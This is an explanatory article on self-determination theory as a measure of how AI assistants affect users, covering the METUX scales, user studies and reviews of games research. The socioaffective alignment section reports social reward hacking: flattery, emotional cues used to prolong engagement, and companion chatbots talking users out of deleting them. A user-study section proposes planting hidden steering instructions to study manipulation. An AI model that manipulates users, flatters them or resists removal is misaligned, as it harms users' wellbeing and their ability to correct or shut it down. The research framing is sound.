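# Self-determination theory as a measure of how AI assistants affect their users, and the risks of applying it shallowly

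## What self-determination theory claims

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation and wellbeing. The American psychologists Edward Deci (1942–2026) and Richard Ryan began building it in the 1970s. Its central claim is that people do well when they satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Roughly, autonomy means acting willingly, competence means being effective, and relatedness means mattering to people who matter to you. Researchers have applied the theory to schools, clinics, sports teams, workplaces and video games, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

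### Origins and growth

The theory grew out of early experiments by Deci, in which people who were paid for an activity they already found interesting sometimes lost interest in it, while people who were told they were doing well kept their interest or gained some. The loss of interest was hard to explain under the behaviourism of the time, which held that a reward strengthens whatever behaviour it follows. Deci and Ryan proposed that payment can make people feel that someone else controls what they do, whereas praise can make them feel that they are good at it.

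Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, describe how they then expanded the theory deliberately slowly, adding a new proposition only after several kinds of study had supported it. The theory now has six "mini-theories", each a set of propositions about one part of motivation. The earliest dates from 1980 and the latest from 2014.

The literature is now very large. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025), in *Future directions for self-determination theory*, counted 16,656 documents in the Web of Science through 2024 that name the theory in their title or abstract. The yearly number of new articles rose from 33 in 2000 to 333 in 2010 and 1,795 in 2020. These figures include documents that mention the theory, whether or not they test it. Tyack and Mekler (2024), in *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research*, found mostly perfunctory uses of the theory in 259 papers on games from human-computer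 interaction (HCI).

### The three needs

Suppose a man has to write to his sister. They stopped speaking two years ago after a quarrel over their mother's care. He wants to apologise without conceding everything, and he has an AI assistant open beside the blank page.

*Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) defines autonomy as the experience of volition and willingness. A person has it when he endorses his actions, thoughts and feelings as his own. For example, a man writing a letter has autonomy over it if he wants to write it and stands behind the sentences he sends.

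SDT distinguishes autonomy from independence, although ordinary English uses "autonomy" for both. Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, point out that people can rely on others or on themselves, and can do either willingly or unwillingly. If the man gladly hands the first draft to the assistant because he knows he gets defensive, he is dependent but autonomous. He would be independent, but might feel no autonomy at all, if he struggled on alone because everyone he asked had refused to help. There is some evidence that the distinction matters. In studies of Belgian and Chinese adolescents that Vansteenkiste and colleagues review, those who felt more volition tended to have higher wellbeing, whether they made their own decisions or relied on their parents for advice.

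Autonomy is also different from having many options. An assistant that proposes eight opening lines gives the man more choice than one that proposes a single line, but he gains little if he would be embarrassed to send any of them. Experiments show that meaningful choice typically raises both autonomy and interest in the task, but Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite work with rope skippers and schoolchildren in which some of the benefits were weaker for very indecisive people. They also cite a comparison of American and Ghanaian adolescents. Having parents who offered choices was associated with better outcomes only among the Americans, while having parents who tried to see things from the adolescent's point of view was associated with better adjustment in both countries.

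Competence is the experience of effectiveness and mastery. It comes from doing something capably and from chances to use and extend one's skills. The man might feel it when he finds the words to admit his fault without grovelling. It drops when a task is too hard, when criticism is constant, or when somebody keeps comparing him with other people.

Relatedness is the experience of warmth, care and belonging. Ryan and Deci consider giving to others as important as receiving care from them, and they include belonging to groups as well as closeness to individuals. Relatedness is the man's main reason for writing.

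Need frustration, the active thwarting of a need, rules out satisfaction, but a need can also go unsatisfied without being thwarted. SDT researchers came to think that frustration should be measured separately from low satisfaction. If the assistant returns a bland, serviceable draft and the man feels neither skilled nor unskilled, his competence satisfaction is low. If it rewrites every line he typed until he concludes that he cannot even write to his own sister, his need for competence is frustrated.

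Older questionnaires put need satisfaction and need frustration on a single scale. In 2011 Bartholomew and colleagues measured them separately in athletes and found only a moderate negative correlation. Frustration predicted burnout, symptoms of disordered eating and negative feelings, and across these outcomes it added predictive information beyond low satisfaction. Today's most widely used questionnaire, the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, also measures them separately. It would be hard to distinguish a dull tool from a harmful one with satisfaction items alone.

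A hungry person looks harder for food, but Deci and Ryan (2000) argue in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* that people whose psychological needs go unmet more readily give up the direct search and settle for defences and substitutes. Later researchers in this tradition count the pursuit of popularity, possessions or a perfect body among the substitutes. If Deci and Ryan are right, people's requests don't reliably show which needs are unmet.

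### Reasons for acting, and the six mini-theories

Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for some separate result. SDT distinguishes between kinds of motivation, whereas many other theories are mainly about how much motivation a person has. SDT also divides extrinsic motivation by how far the person has internalised an outside reason, or made it their own.

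| Motive | What moves the person | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing in particular; there is no real intention | He types a few words and expects nothing to come of it |
| External regulation | Reward, punishment or pressure from others | His wife refuses to host his family until he writes |
| Introjected regulation | Guilt, shame, or self-esteem that hangs on the act | He would feel like a bad brother if he didn't |
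| Identified regulation | A conscious belief that the act is worthwhile | He thinks he owes her the apology |
| Integrated regulation | The same belief, in harmony with his other values | Owning up to mistakes is how he tries to live |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment | He likes getting a hard sentence right |

SDT classes external and introjected regulation as controlled, and identified, integrated and intrinsic motives as autonomous. Guilt comes from inside a person, but SDT still counts it as control because the person is giving in to a pressure they have absorbed but never fully accepted. Tyack and Mekler note that these motives can also mix, as when someone works for money, for approval, from conviction and out of interest at the same time.

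The classification is useful only if the kinds of motive lead to different behaviour. Ryan and Deci hold that external pressure moves people powerfully but only while it lasts, and they cite a longitudinal study of elite swimmers in which autonomous motives promoted long-term persistence. On that view, if the first letter gets no answer, the man who thinks he owes the apology is likelier to send a second than the man whose wife insisted.

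The mini-theories turn this picture into propositions. *Theory*, the overview on SDT's own website, gives short statements of all six.

Cognitive evaluation theory (1980) is about what sustains or undermines intrinsic motivation. In this theory, the effect of a reward, a deadline or a comment depends on its functional significance, which is what the person takes it to mean. He may take it as information about how he is doing, an attempt to control him, or a sign that he cannot succeed. When the assistant tells the man that his second paragraph is the strongest, his interest in the writing should hold or grow if he takes this as feedback, and fall if he takes it as pressure to cut the rest.

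Organismic integration theory (1985) covers extrinsic motivation and the steps of internalisation, the process by which people make outside reasons their own. People tend to do this, and they get further when those around them support the three needs. A man who started the letter on his wife's orders may come to believe in it, and is more likely to if she listens to his side of the quarrel than if she repeats the threat.

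Causality orientations theory (1985) describes three orientations that everyone has, in lasting proportions that differ between people. An autonomy orientation directs attention to interests and chances to grow, a control orientation to rewards and demands, and an impersonal orientation to the prospect of failure. If an assistant suggests wording for a letter, a mainly autonomy-oriented writer might weigh it, a mainly control-oriented writer might treat it as an instruction, and a mainly impersonally oriented writer might take it as proof that his own wording was hopeless.

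Basic psychological needs theory (1995) ties the needs to wellbeing. All three are essential, and thwarting any one does a distinct harm that satisfying the others can't make up for. If the man felt pushed into sending the letter, his wellbeing suffers even if the letter is excellent and he feels capable.

Goal contents theory (1996) separates goals such as personal growth, close relationships and community from goals such as wealth, looks and fame. Pursuing the second kind tends to go with lower wellbeing, partly because it satisfies the needs less. So it should matter for the man's wellbeing whether he is writing to get his sister back or to look reasonable to the cousins.

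Relationships motivation theory (2014) holds that people need some close relationships, and that in the best ones, partners give each other affection and support each other's autonomy and competence. Withholding affection to control a partner is especially damaging. For example, a letter that offers a sister peace only if she first admits she was wrong would force her to choose between closeness and her own view of what happened.

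### What makes something a basic need

In SDT, a need is a psychological nutrient without which people do not thrive. This is much narrower than the everyday sense, in which a child can need a toy. Ryan and Deci compare a need with vitamin C, which a sailor must have to avoid scurvy whether or not he wants it.

Vansteenkiste and colleagues list nine criteria for a basic psychological need. Five are basic criteria. The need must be: psychological, not bodily; essential, so that satisfying it helps people and frustrating it harms them; inherent, a product of human evolution; distinct, with experiences of its own that are not a by-product of another need's frustration; and universal. The other four criteria follow from these. The need's effects should be pervasive, appearing in thought, feeling, behaviour and biology. The need should be specific enough for people to describe its satisfaction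 in ordinary language. It should direct people to seek out situations that satisfy it. It should also explain how a social setting affects wellbeing.

These criteria have excluded some proposed needs. Self-esteem fails on distinctness, because worries about self-worth mostly surface when one of the three needs is already frustrated. Ryan had helped propose beneficence, the sense of having a good effect on others, as a fourth need, and he and Martela had shown that it adds to wellbeing beyond the existing three. But a basic need must also contribute to ill-being when it is frustrated. When they tested this, the sense of having a bad effect on others predicted no ill-being beyond what frustration of the three needs already predicted. They concluded that beneficence may improve wellbeing without being a basic need. Novelty and morality are still under consideration.

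The boldest criterion is universality, the claim that anyone who experiences satisfaction of a need will benefit and anyone who experiences its frustration will suffer, whatever their culture, personality or stated wishes. It is also the criterion most easily misread, as a claim that all cultures prize autonomy equally or that the same treatment satisfies everyone. A parent who checks homework can seem meddlesome to one child and helpful to another. Similarly, an assistant that corrects grammar without asking could frustrate one user and support another without contradicting the theory.

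Chen and colleagues found that each need was uniquely related to wellbeing in samples from Peru, China, Belgium and the United States, and Tay and Diener found much the same across 123 countries. But these are associations between people's own reports. They are consistent with the claim that the needs are nutrients, but also with the possibility that contented people give more positive answers to every question.

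### What would count against it

Ryan and Deci accept the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and they judge that SDT has survived its challenges so far. Their most easily refuted claim, made in a 2000 paper, is that optimal, healthy development never occurs when a person's need for autonomy, competence or relatedness is neglected. People who flourish for years with one of these needs unmet would refute the theory as it stands. So would people who reliably suffer when their needs are satisfied or benefit when they are frustrated. Vansteenkiste and colleagues report no evidence of either, only differences in how much people benefit.

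Most published tests are a poor match for this claim. In *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, Ding and Kuvaas (2025) argue that SDT treats need satisfaction as necessary for wellbeing, and that the usual regression techniques are unsuited to testing this. A regression estimates how much wellbeing rises on average as need satisfaction rises. Necessity means that nobody below a certain level of autonomy, for example, reaches high wellbeing. On a graph with need satisfaction along the bottom and wellbeing up the side, the top left corner would have to be empty. A regression can show a steep average slope even when some people fall in that corner.

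Necessary condition analysis tests whether people can score high on an outcome while scoring low on a condition thought to be necessary for it, and its first results for the three needs are mixed. Ding and Kuvaas found all three necessary for employees to thrive. Across three samples summarised by Howard and colleagues, Olafsen and Marescaux generally found that autonomy and low frustration of competence were necessary, but they did not consistently find this for relatedness at work. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that those employees met their need for relatedness through friends and family outside work. But the more places in which people can satisfy a need, the harder it is for a study of any single setting to count against the theory.

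The theory also risks circularity. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe the three needs as integral to the idea of a fully functioning person. If researchers include need satisfaction in their definition of functioning well, they will never find a counterexample. A fair test needs an outcome measured independently of the needs, such as depressive symptoms, sleep, or whether people keep going when no one is watching.

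### Safety-relevant user studies

A user study observes or questions people as they use a system. The study is relevant to safety when its result bears on whether an assistant manipulates people, erodes their skills, isolates them or makes them dependent, or on whether people can oversee it. Whether the man prefers his draft in a side panel is a design question. Researchers can add questions about the three needs to either kind of study, and they can use the METUX model, which is based on SDT, to sort the answers by level, from the interface up to life as a whole.

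To study dependence, researchers might recruit people who have written difficult letters with an assistant for six months, take the assistant away, and compare their unaided letters with those of people who never had one. They could also record whether the participants still ask a friend to read a draft. Someone may rely on the assistant willingly and still be able to manage without it, so the researchers would have to measure willingness and ability separately.

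To test for manipulation, the researchers could give half the participants an assistant with a hidden instruction, such as to steer people who mention family quarrels towards a paid mediation service. They would record who signs up, then reveal the instruction and ask whether people still stand by the decision. This would help distinguish choices that people disown once they learn how they came about from choices they were merely helped to make.

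The researchers test human oversight by planting an error in the assistant's draft, such as the wrong year for the mother's operation or a sentence in which the man concedes a debt he has always disputed. They count how many participants catch it before pressing send. If the assistant sends messages on its own, they would also time how long participants take to notice a bad message going out, and check whether they know how to stop the next one.

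## The case for judging AI assistants by users' psychological needs

Companies often judge a product by how much people like it and use it. Suppose a man wants to write to his sister after a quarrel. He spends three evenings discussing the quarrel with an AI assistant and rates every conversation highly, but he still hasn't written the letter. The assistant has done well by both measures. Researchers who favour measuring psychological needs would ask whether he meant to spend his evenings this way, whether he feels better able to write to his sister, and whether he feels closer to anybody.

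Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) made the general argument four years before ChatGPT, in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. They wrote that designers had moved from making products usable to making them enjoyable and engaging, generally to increase use. But a game or a phone can be so engaging that it crowds out things that are good for people. The approaches to wellbeing in design that they reviewed gave no guidance on telling healthy engagement from addictive engagement, and they thought designers could use the three needs to do so.

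### Why these three needs

A questionnaire could ask about things such as fun, gratitude or a sense of meaning, but Peters and colleagues prefer the needs because of the research behind them. They cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 184 studies on health. Patients whose health care supported their autonomy tended to report more need satisfaction, which in turn predicted better health. Another meta-analysis, of 128 studies, supported what Deci's early experiments had suggested about rewards and praise. Applied to assistants, that finding implies that a badge for writing seven days in a row should weaken the man's interest in writing, while a specific comment on a good paragraph should strengthen it, even if both please him equally.

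This research comes from clinics, laboratories and other settings without AI assistants. Applying the results to AI assistants requires accepting SDT's claim that the needs are universal. If the needs are essential to everyone's well-being, as the theory holds, it shouldn't matter much whether a doctor or a chatbot thwarts them. The more someone doubts this claim, the less reason they have to trust need scores for AI assistants.

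Peters and colleagues also consider the needs safe to aim for, because nobody can have too much autonomy, competence or belonging. People can get bored or have too much unwanted company, but they don't wish they were less competent or belonged less. Designers can easily provide too much stimulation, however. The needs are therefore attractive targets for a system that optimizes hard for its target, since more engagement eventually does harm, whereas more autonomy, on this view, never does. But the argument is about the needs themselves, and a high questionnaire score is only evidence that a need has been met.

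The needs also correspond to familiar worries about AI. *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (Calvo, Peters and colleagues, 2020) links competence to the fear that AI will take over people's jobs and skills, autonomy to the fear that it will take over the world, and relatedness to the fear that it will replace human company. The link between autonomy and takeover is loose, since researchers could hardly predict a takeover from a questionnaire about an assistant. The needs correspond more closely to harms that a user study can look for. Deskilling should eventually frustrate competence, isolation should frustrate relatedness, and people who feel unable to stop using something lack autonomy.

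*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used the needs in this way. The study asked young adults about dependence on chatbots in an online questionnaire, found a connection between dependence and the wasting of users' abilities, and used SDT to discuss the harms. Because it used the theory to interpret its results, those results don't test whether unmet needs explain dependence.

### METUX, sphere by sphere

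"Supporting autonomy" can describe both a settings menu and a self-driving car that lets a person with poor sight travel alone. Peters and colleagues built the METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) to distinguish such cases. It divides a technology's effects into six spheres, and questionnaires now exist for the first five.

*Adoption* runs from first hearing about a product to first using it. This stage of the model covers why people take the product up. The man tries the assistant because he hopes it will help him find the words, while a colleague may use it only because their employer insists. In a questionnaire called Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption (ACTA), people rate how far they agree with various reasons for using the product, for example that they feel pressured to use it, that it will look good to others, or that it will be of value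 in their lives. Two more items cover whether they expect to be able to use it. ACTA has no items on relatedness as a need. Peters and colleagues reason that someone who installs a video-calling app in the hope of seeing his grandchildren has a good reason to adopt it, but hasn't yet become any closer to them.

*Interface* covers the controls, navigation and display. For a chat assistant, this would include whether the man can find yesterday's draft or stop a reply halfway through. Bad controls frustrate competence and autonomy. The questionnaire for this sphere, TENS-Interface (Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction), is adapted from one for video games. Peters and colleagues warn designers against adding social features to the interface just to increase relatedness. A share button in a private journal, for example, may make people less honest in it.

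TENS-Task measures how users experience a *task*, which is a distinct activity that the product makes possible, such as counting steps in a fitness app or redrafting a paragraph with an assistant. Someone can find the step counter easy to read and still feel unable to reach the daily target.

*Behaviour* is the larger activity that the tasks serve, which for the man is repairing things with his sister. Tasks can go well without helping that larger activity. Peters and colleagues imagine someone who becomes very good with calendar software but feels no more in control of his time, and perhaps less, once he sees all his appointments on one screen. In 2018 they recommended adapting existing questionnaires to each behaviour, and a TENS-Behaviour scale now exists.

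*Life* covers everything beyond the technology. TENS-Life asks people how the product has affected their needs overall, including whether it takes up more of their time than they think it should. A simple tool such as an egg timer is unlikely to affect a person's life this broadly, but Peters and colleagues hold that anyone who claims a technology improves wellbeing, or merely does no harm, has to measure its effects at this level.

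*Society* includes people who never use the product. Peters and colleagues give the example of drivers who would lose their livelihoods to self-driving cars. In the letter example, it would include the sister. This sphere has no TENS questionnaire. Peters and colleagues suggest population surveys of flourishing and expect it to be by far the hardest sphere to assess.

Separating the levels is useful because a technology can satisfy people's needs at one level and frustrate them at another. The main example in the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Technology* is a game or social media app that satisfies autonomy and competence from moment to moment. If use becomes compulsive, work and relationships suffer and the person feels less and less in control. The same could happen with an assistant. A typical laboratory session, with an hour of use and a questionnaire at the end, would measure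 effects at the interface and task levels. Dependence and isolation belong mostly to the life sphere, so a researcher who found high autonomy in such a session would learn little about either.

### The 2023 test of the scales

The original questionnaires were first attempts and were validated further in 2023, according to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales*. The early versions combined need satisfaction and need frustration, and the sample was too small to check whether the items grouped as the theory predicts. METUX's three authors and a colleague therefore wrote separate satisfaction and frustration items for each need in the interface, task, behaviour and life spheres. They left relatedness out of the interface scale because they reasoned that buttons and menus do little to connect people.

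They first tried the new items on 353 people who used either Facebook or a university learning platform. They then surveyed 1,221 people, about 300 users each of Facebook, TikTok and the learning platforms Blackboard and Moodle. Based on those answers, they cut every subscale to three items. The items within each subscale agreed well with one another, and feeling competent with the interface correlated at 0.76 with scores on a standard usability questionnaire. In all four spheres, people who reported more need satisfaction gave the technology higher star ratings and were more willing to recommend it.

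The most useful evidence against relying on engagement is that need scores in the life sphere correlated only weakly, at best, with how often people used the technology. So a company that counts visits would learn almost nothing about its users' needs.

The researchers also counted users who scored above the midpoint for both satisfaction of a need at the interface and frustration of the same need in life. All of these people would have counted as successes in a usability test. For autonomy, they made up 9% of TikTok users, 5% of Facebook users, 5% of Blackboard users and 3% of Moodle users. For competence, the figures were 7%, 10%, 3% and 4%.

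It is less clear what is wrong in these people's lives. Blackboard matches Facebook on autonomy, but presumably few students scroll through Blackboard compulsively. They use it because their university makes them. The pattern may therefore reflect obligation as well as compulsion. The analysis was also exploratory. The researchers excluded only participants who failed both attention checks, so careless answers may account for some of these small percentages.

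It is also unclear how much the scales add to asking people whether they like a product, since need satisfaction correlated so closely with liking. The study had no separate measure of wellbeing, so it could not show whether need scores predicted wellbeing better than star ratings did. None of the four technologies was an AI assistant, although researchers have begun to use the scales on assistants. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a language model filled in TENS-Life about other models' advice to simulated help-seekers.

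### Voice assistants and YouTube

*Designing Conversational Agents* (Yang and Aurisicchio, 2021), an early study that applied SDT to the design of conversational assistants, covered much simpler assistants than today's. It drew on interviews in early 2019 with 14 people, of whom seven mostly used Alexa, six Google Assistant and one Cortana. For competence, the interviewers asked how capable people felt of using the assistant and whether they knew what it could do. For autonomy they asked about control and flexibility, and for relatedness about feeling connected to other people.

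People felt less competent when they suspected that they were using only a fraction of the assistant's abilities, and when they had to phrase a question in a particular way to get an answer. One asked how sweet a new kind of blueberry was and got an extract from Wikipedia. They felt less autonomous when the assistant behaved unpredictably or when they had to do things its way. To move an alarm, one user had to cancel it and set another. People valued "routines", which let them decide what the assistant would do when they said "good morning". Many worried about the device listening to them. As for relatedness, hardly anyone said that the assistant made them feel connected to others, and several had never wanted it to.

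Yang and Aurisicchio turned these findings into ten design guidelines, including advice to tell users what the system can do and to let them see and delete their data. The complaints are dated because today's assistants handle loosely worded questions well, but the method still works. By asking about each need separately, the interviewers traced a general feeling ("I don't get the most out of it") to a cause that a designer could fix. Their autonomy questions fit the theory less well because they asked mainly how much control people had, which SDT distinguishes from willingness. One participant thought that more control over the assistant would mean a less intelligent one, and that a more intelligent one would hide more from her. Someone might willingly choose the more intelligent assistant despite having less control over it.

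Calvo and colleagues defined autonomy more carefully. They proposed that a person has autonomy when using a technology if they act willingly and endorse what they do, if they are free of pressure, compulsion and the feeling of being controlled, and if nobody is deceiving or deliberately misinforming them.

They then went through YouTube sphere by sphere. Most people adopt it freely, though people who publish videos may feel that its dominance leaves them little choice. At the interface, viewers can jump back ten seconds, but the next video starts by itself unless they have found the setting that stops it. At the level of tasks, search gives people access to a vast library, but misleading headlines lead them to watch things they didn't intend to. In the behaviour sphere, a student might open a lecture, notice a recommended video and forget what he came for. At the level of life, one person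 might take up yoga while another can't stop watching. At the level of society, YouTube gives people new ways to organise but also spreads disinformation faster.

Their main example is the recommendation system. A viewer who likes one mildly bigoted video may see more and stronger ones, each with thousands of approving votes from people the system also chose to show it to. He comes to think nearly everyone agrees with him. Calvo and colleagues point out that this viewer is likely to feel highly autonomous, but by their definition he isn't, because the selection misleads him about what other people think and he might act differently if he knew. The third condition concerns how the system treats the person, so researchers can't establish it just by asking him how he feels. An assistant that quietly steered the man towards a paid mediator would raise the same problem.

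Much of this case comes from people with a stake in it. Ryan co-founded both SDT and Immersyve, a consulting firm that assesses motivation, and Google has paid Calvo and Peters for training in wellbeing-supportive design. They declared these interests, but independent tests of their model are still more valuable because of them.

### Socioaffective alignment

In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to act on people's goals or values. The usual methods assume that those goals are fixed beforehand and unaffected by the system. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails when people feel they are in a relationship with the system. They expect this feeling to become more common as assistants remember more about each user and do more on the user's behalf. Memory gives the exchanges a shared past,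 and an assistant that knows someone well is harder to replace. The relationship can then change both what the user wants and how the user judges the results, so an alignment method that learns from the user's wishes and ratings is learning from wishes and ratings the assistant has helped to shape. Socioaffective alignment takes this mutual influence into account.

Kirk and colleagues call the main danger social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, an assistant uses social and emotional cues to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. One example is flattery, which training on users' approval can produce without anyone intending it. Another is a companion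 chatbot that tries to talk people out of deleting it, as Replika chatbots have done. This relates to an older safety concern, that people should be able to correct a system or shut it down without resistance. Even if the system doesn't resist, a user may be too attached to turn it off.

If an assistant can change what people want, giving them what they want is not enough. One needs another account of what is good for them, and Kirk and colleagues take theirs from SDT. If Deci and Ryan are right that people with unmet needs often settle for substitutes, people's requests were an unreliable guide to what is good for them even before assistants began to influence those requests.

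Each need creates a dilemma within a single person. For competence, the dilemma is between the person's present and future interests. The man wants the letter finished tonight, and an assistant that writes it for him gives him a shallow sense of competence. Asking him to try the first paragraph himself might help him more in the long run. Kirk and colleagues call such deliberate obstacles "friction by design".

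The dilemma about autonomy concerns which of a person's views are their own and which come from the system. After six months of conversations, the assistant may have shaped much of the man's opinion of the quarrel. The company people keep always shapes their opinions, so the assistant's influence isn't illegitimate in itself. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is still hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

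For relatedness, the dilemma is between comfort from an AI and ties with people. An assistant that always listens may relieve the man's loneliness, but if it never disagrees with him, he may get worse at dealing with people who do, including his sister. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness and poor relationships often precede a strong attachment to AI, so if the attachment harms his relationships, it could grow stronger as a result.

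Their paper, which reports no experiment, makes a good case that alignment research needs a description of human welfare beyond current preferences. It doesn't show that SDT supplies the best one. In the first dilemma, SDT counts both the relief of a finished letter and the ability to write the next one towards competence, but it doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 24 people used ordinary ChatGPT and several versions with added obstacles. One version hid the reply until the user did something to reveal it, and another, called Elenchus, kept asking questions. Every kind of obstacle raised scores for mental demand, effort and frustration on a workload questionnaire, where "frustration" means annoyance, not the thwarting of a psychological need.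 One participant, who already knew what they wanted to argue and was looking for supporting material, found the continued questioning merely frustrating.

The result means that a short study would tend to favour the frictionless assistant, but it doesn't refute friction by design, which accepts some discomfort now for the sake of skill later. It also fits SDT's idea of functional significance, because the same question can strike one person as help with thinking and another as an obstacle. A designer can't know which without finding out what the person came for.

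### From feature to need to outcome

To test the theory, researchers must trace how a change to a feature affects a psychological need, and how that need affects an outcome that matters, such as wellbeing or whether people keep using the technology. Peters and colleagues describe the needs as mediators, meaning that features affect outcomes through them.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Peng and colleagues on a video game that players control by exercising. One feature gave players more autonomy, and another adjusted the difficulty to suit them. The researchers switched each feature on for some players and off for others. Players enjoyed the game more with the features on, and a statistical analysis suggested that changes in autonomy and competence accounted for the difference. This is more informative than finding only that people liked a feature, because it suggests why they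 liked it and therefore what else might work.

The guidelines in *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021) offer candidates for the first link. They condense more than 30 years of SDT research into the characteristics of a setting that support wellbeing, and apply them to technology. The table shows how a few such chains might look for the letter-writing assistant. The last question comes from TENS-Life, and the others are illustrative examples.

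| Feature | Predicted effect on a need | Question to the user | Outcome that should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what he wants his sister to understand before drafting anything | More autonomy: the letter feels like his own | How far does the letter express what you wanted to say? | He still stands by it a month later |
| Comments on his draft and leaves the rewriting to him | More competence | How capable do you feel of writing the next letter? | He writes a better letter next time, without help |
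| Suggests that he show the draft to a brother who knows both sides | More relatedness | How connected do you feel to your family? | He is in touch with more of them three months later |
| Sends reminders to come back and talk about the quarrel | Autonomy frustration | "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should" | He tries to cut down and finds it hard |

The prediction in each row can be wrong in two places. If the assistant's comments leave the man feeling no more capable, the designer was wrong about the feature. If he does feel more capable but his next letter is no better, either the feeling was mistaken or the competence he felt wasn't the kind the outcome required. A study that measures nothing beyond the third column can detect the first kind of failure but not the second.

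Recent research has begun to examine how AI assistants affect users' psychological needs. According to the literature review in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), students who learn with AI report more satisfaction of autonomy and competence, with much smaller gains in relatedness. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) studies people who talk to language models about their lives. It found support for all three needs, as users described learning to cope with stress and to put difficult feelings into words. The paper adds that the new sense of competence might be provisional or even misleading. Finding out would require measuring how people cope on their own.

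The needs may also matter for different outcomes. *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision Making* reports an experiment with a decision-making chatbot in which all three needs were important for satisfaction and engagement, but only competence and autonomy were associated with accurate decisions. That is a reason to keep the three scores separate, because in an average a warm manner would make up for bad help.

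### An experiment on helping an AI agent

The most direct test of the chain so far is *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which people helped an AI agent instead of being helped by one. The study varied all three needs independently. Earlier research had found that helping other people improves the helper's mood, especially when the helper's needs are met.

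The 295 participants met an agent called Chati, which ran partly on GPT-4. Chati told them it was designing a messaging app and asked for their opinions. Eight groups helped Chati, one for each combination of the three needs being supported or unsupported. Chati never asked a ninth group for help. Each group had between 30 and 36 people.

To create relatedness, Chati first chatted with people for about five minutes about music and films, and expressed some of the same tastes. The other participants spent the same time filling in a questionnaire about technology. To support competence, Chati explained why each person's answers were useful, why it asked each question, and how it would use the reply. Without this support, it only thanked them. To support autonomy, Chati said that helping was entirely optional and that it would respect either decision. Without this support, it said that it needed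 help and told people to say when they were ready.

People noticed the manipulations. On scales from 1 to 7, average relatedness was 4.94 with the chat and 3.60 without it. The corresponding figures were 5.94 and 4.60 for competence, and 6.51 and 4.68 for autonomy. The researchers then compared changes in positive feelings, negative feelings, self-esteem and loneliness between surveys before and after the task.

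Helping by itself made a reliable difference to only one of the four measures, loneliness, which fell by 0.47 points among helpers and 0.16 among the rest. Support for competence and autonomy mattered more. Positive feelings rose by 0.17 points with competence support and fell by 0.18 without it, and the figures for autonomy support were similar, a rise of 0.18 and a fall of 0.20. Loneliness fell about twice as far with either kind of support as without it. Competence support also reduced negative feelings, and autonomy support raised self-esteem slightly.

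People who had chatted with Chati, which was meant to support relatedness, did not differ reliably from people who hadn't on any of the four outcomes. Zhu and colleagues report that positive feelings improved when the agent did *not* meet the need for relatedness, but that comparison is with the people who never helped at all, so it doesn't show that friendliness did harm. Friendliness did seem to matter in combination with the other needs. When Chati supported both competence and autonomy, positive feelings rose more among people who had not chatted with it first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a friendly start raises expectations, though they didn't measure them.

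The researchers explain the missing effect by saying that five minutes is too short to form a strong tie, and that people may not expect helping an AI to bring them closer to it. The timing of the surveys suggests another explanation. The researchers took their "before" measurements after the chat, so the baseline would already have included any lift from it. The groups did differ in positive feelings at that point, and the researchers adjusted for the difference. The experiment can therefore test whether an earlier chat makes helping more rewarding, but not whether the chat was good for people.

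The autonomy result may also be biased, because Zhu and colleagues dropped 93 people who declined to help. If more people declined when Chati told them that they were free to, then those who stayed in the autonomy groups were keener to help from the start, which may partly explain their better mood. Random assignment normally rules this out, but not when more people drop out of one condition than another.

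The competence result avoids that problem, and it is good evidence that a few sentences from an AI can affect a need and, with it, a person's mood within 20 minutes. But Chati's app was a cover story. People felt more competent and less lonely when the agent told them how their ideas would shape a design that did not exist.

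## The case that the theory is mostly used perfunctorily

Zhu and colleagues built the Chati experiment around SDT's claims about the three needs. Many other papers use the theory perfunctorily, citing it or borrowing its questionnaires without using its propositions to design the study or interpret the results. The best evidence of how common this is comes from research on video games, which adopted SDT years before research on AI assistants did.

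### Two reviews of games research

*Self-Determination Theory in HCI Games Research* (Tyack and Mekler, 2020) reviews 110 papers from CHI and CHI PLAY, the leading conferences for games research in human-computer interaction. Seventy of the papers used at least one questionnaire based on SDT, but only three named any of its six mini-theories, in each case cognitive evaluation theory. Most of the papers (83%) used SDT descriptively, restating its main ideas, often briefly, without explaining how they related to the study. In one paper, the only statement linked to SDT was a claim to have made an activity intrinsically motivating by appealing to intrinsic motivation.

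For their 2024 review, Tyack and Mekler widened the search to six conferences and journals. They excluded 171 papers that were themselves reviews or barely touched on SDT or games, so their figures leave out the most casual citations. That left 259 papers, including the original 110, which they coded again. They gave each paper one main code, based on its most demanding use of the theory.

| Code | What the authors do with SDT | Papers |
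|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Cite it as background or borrow its questionnaires; the study would be much the same without it | 142 |
| Analytic | Derive a hypothesis from it, justify a method or explain results with it, compare it with their findings, or contest it | 96 |
| Generative | Base a design on it, or propose an addition to it | 21 |

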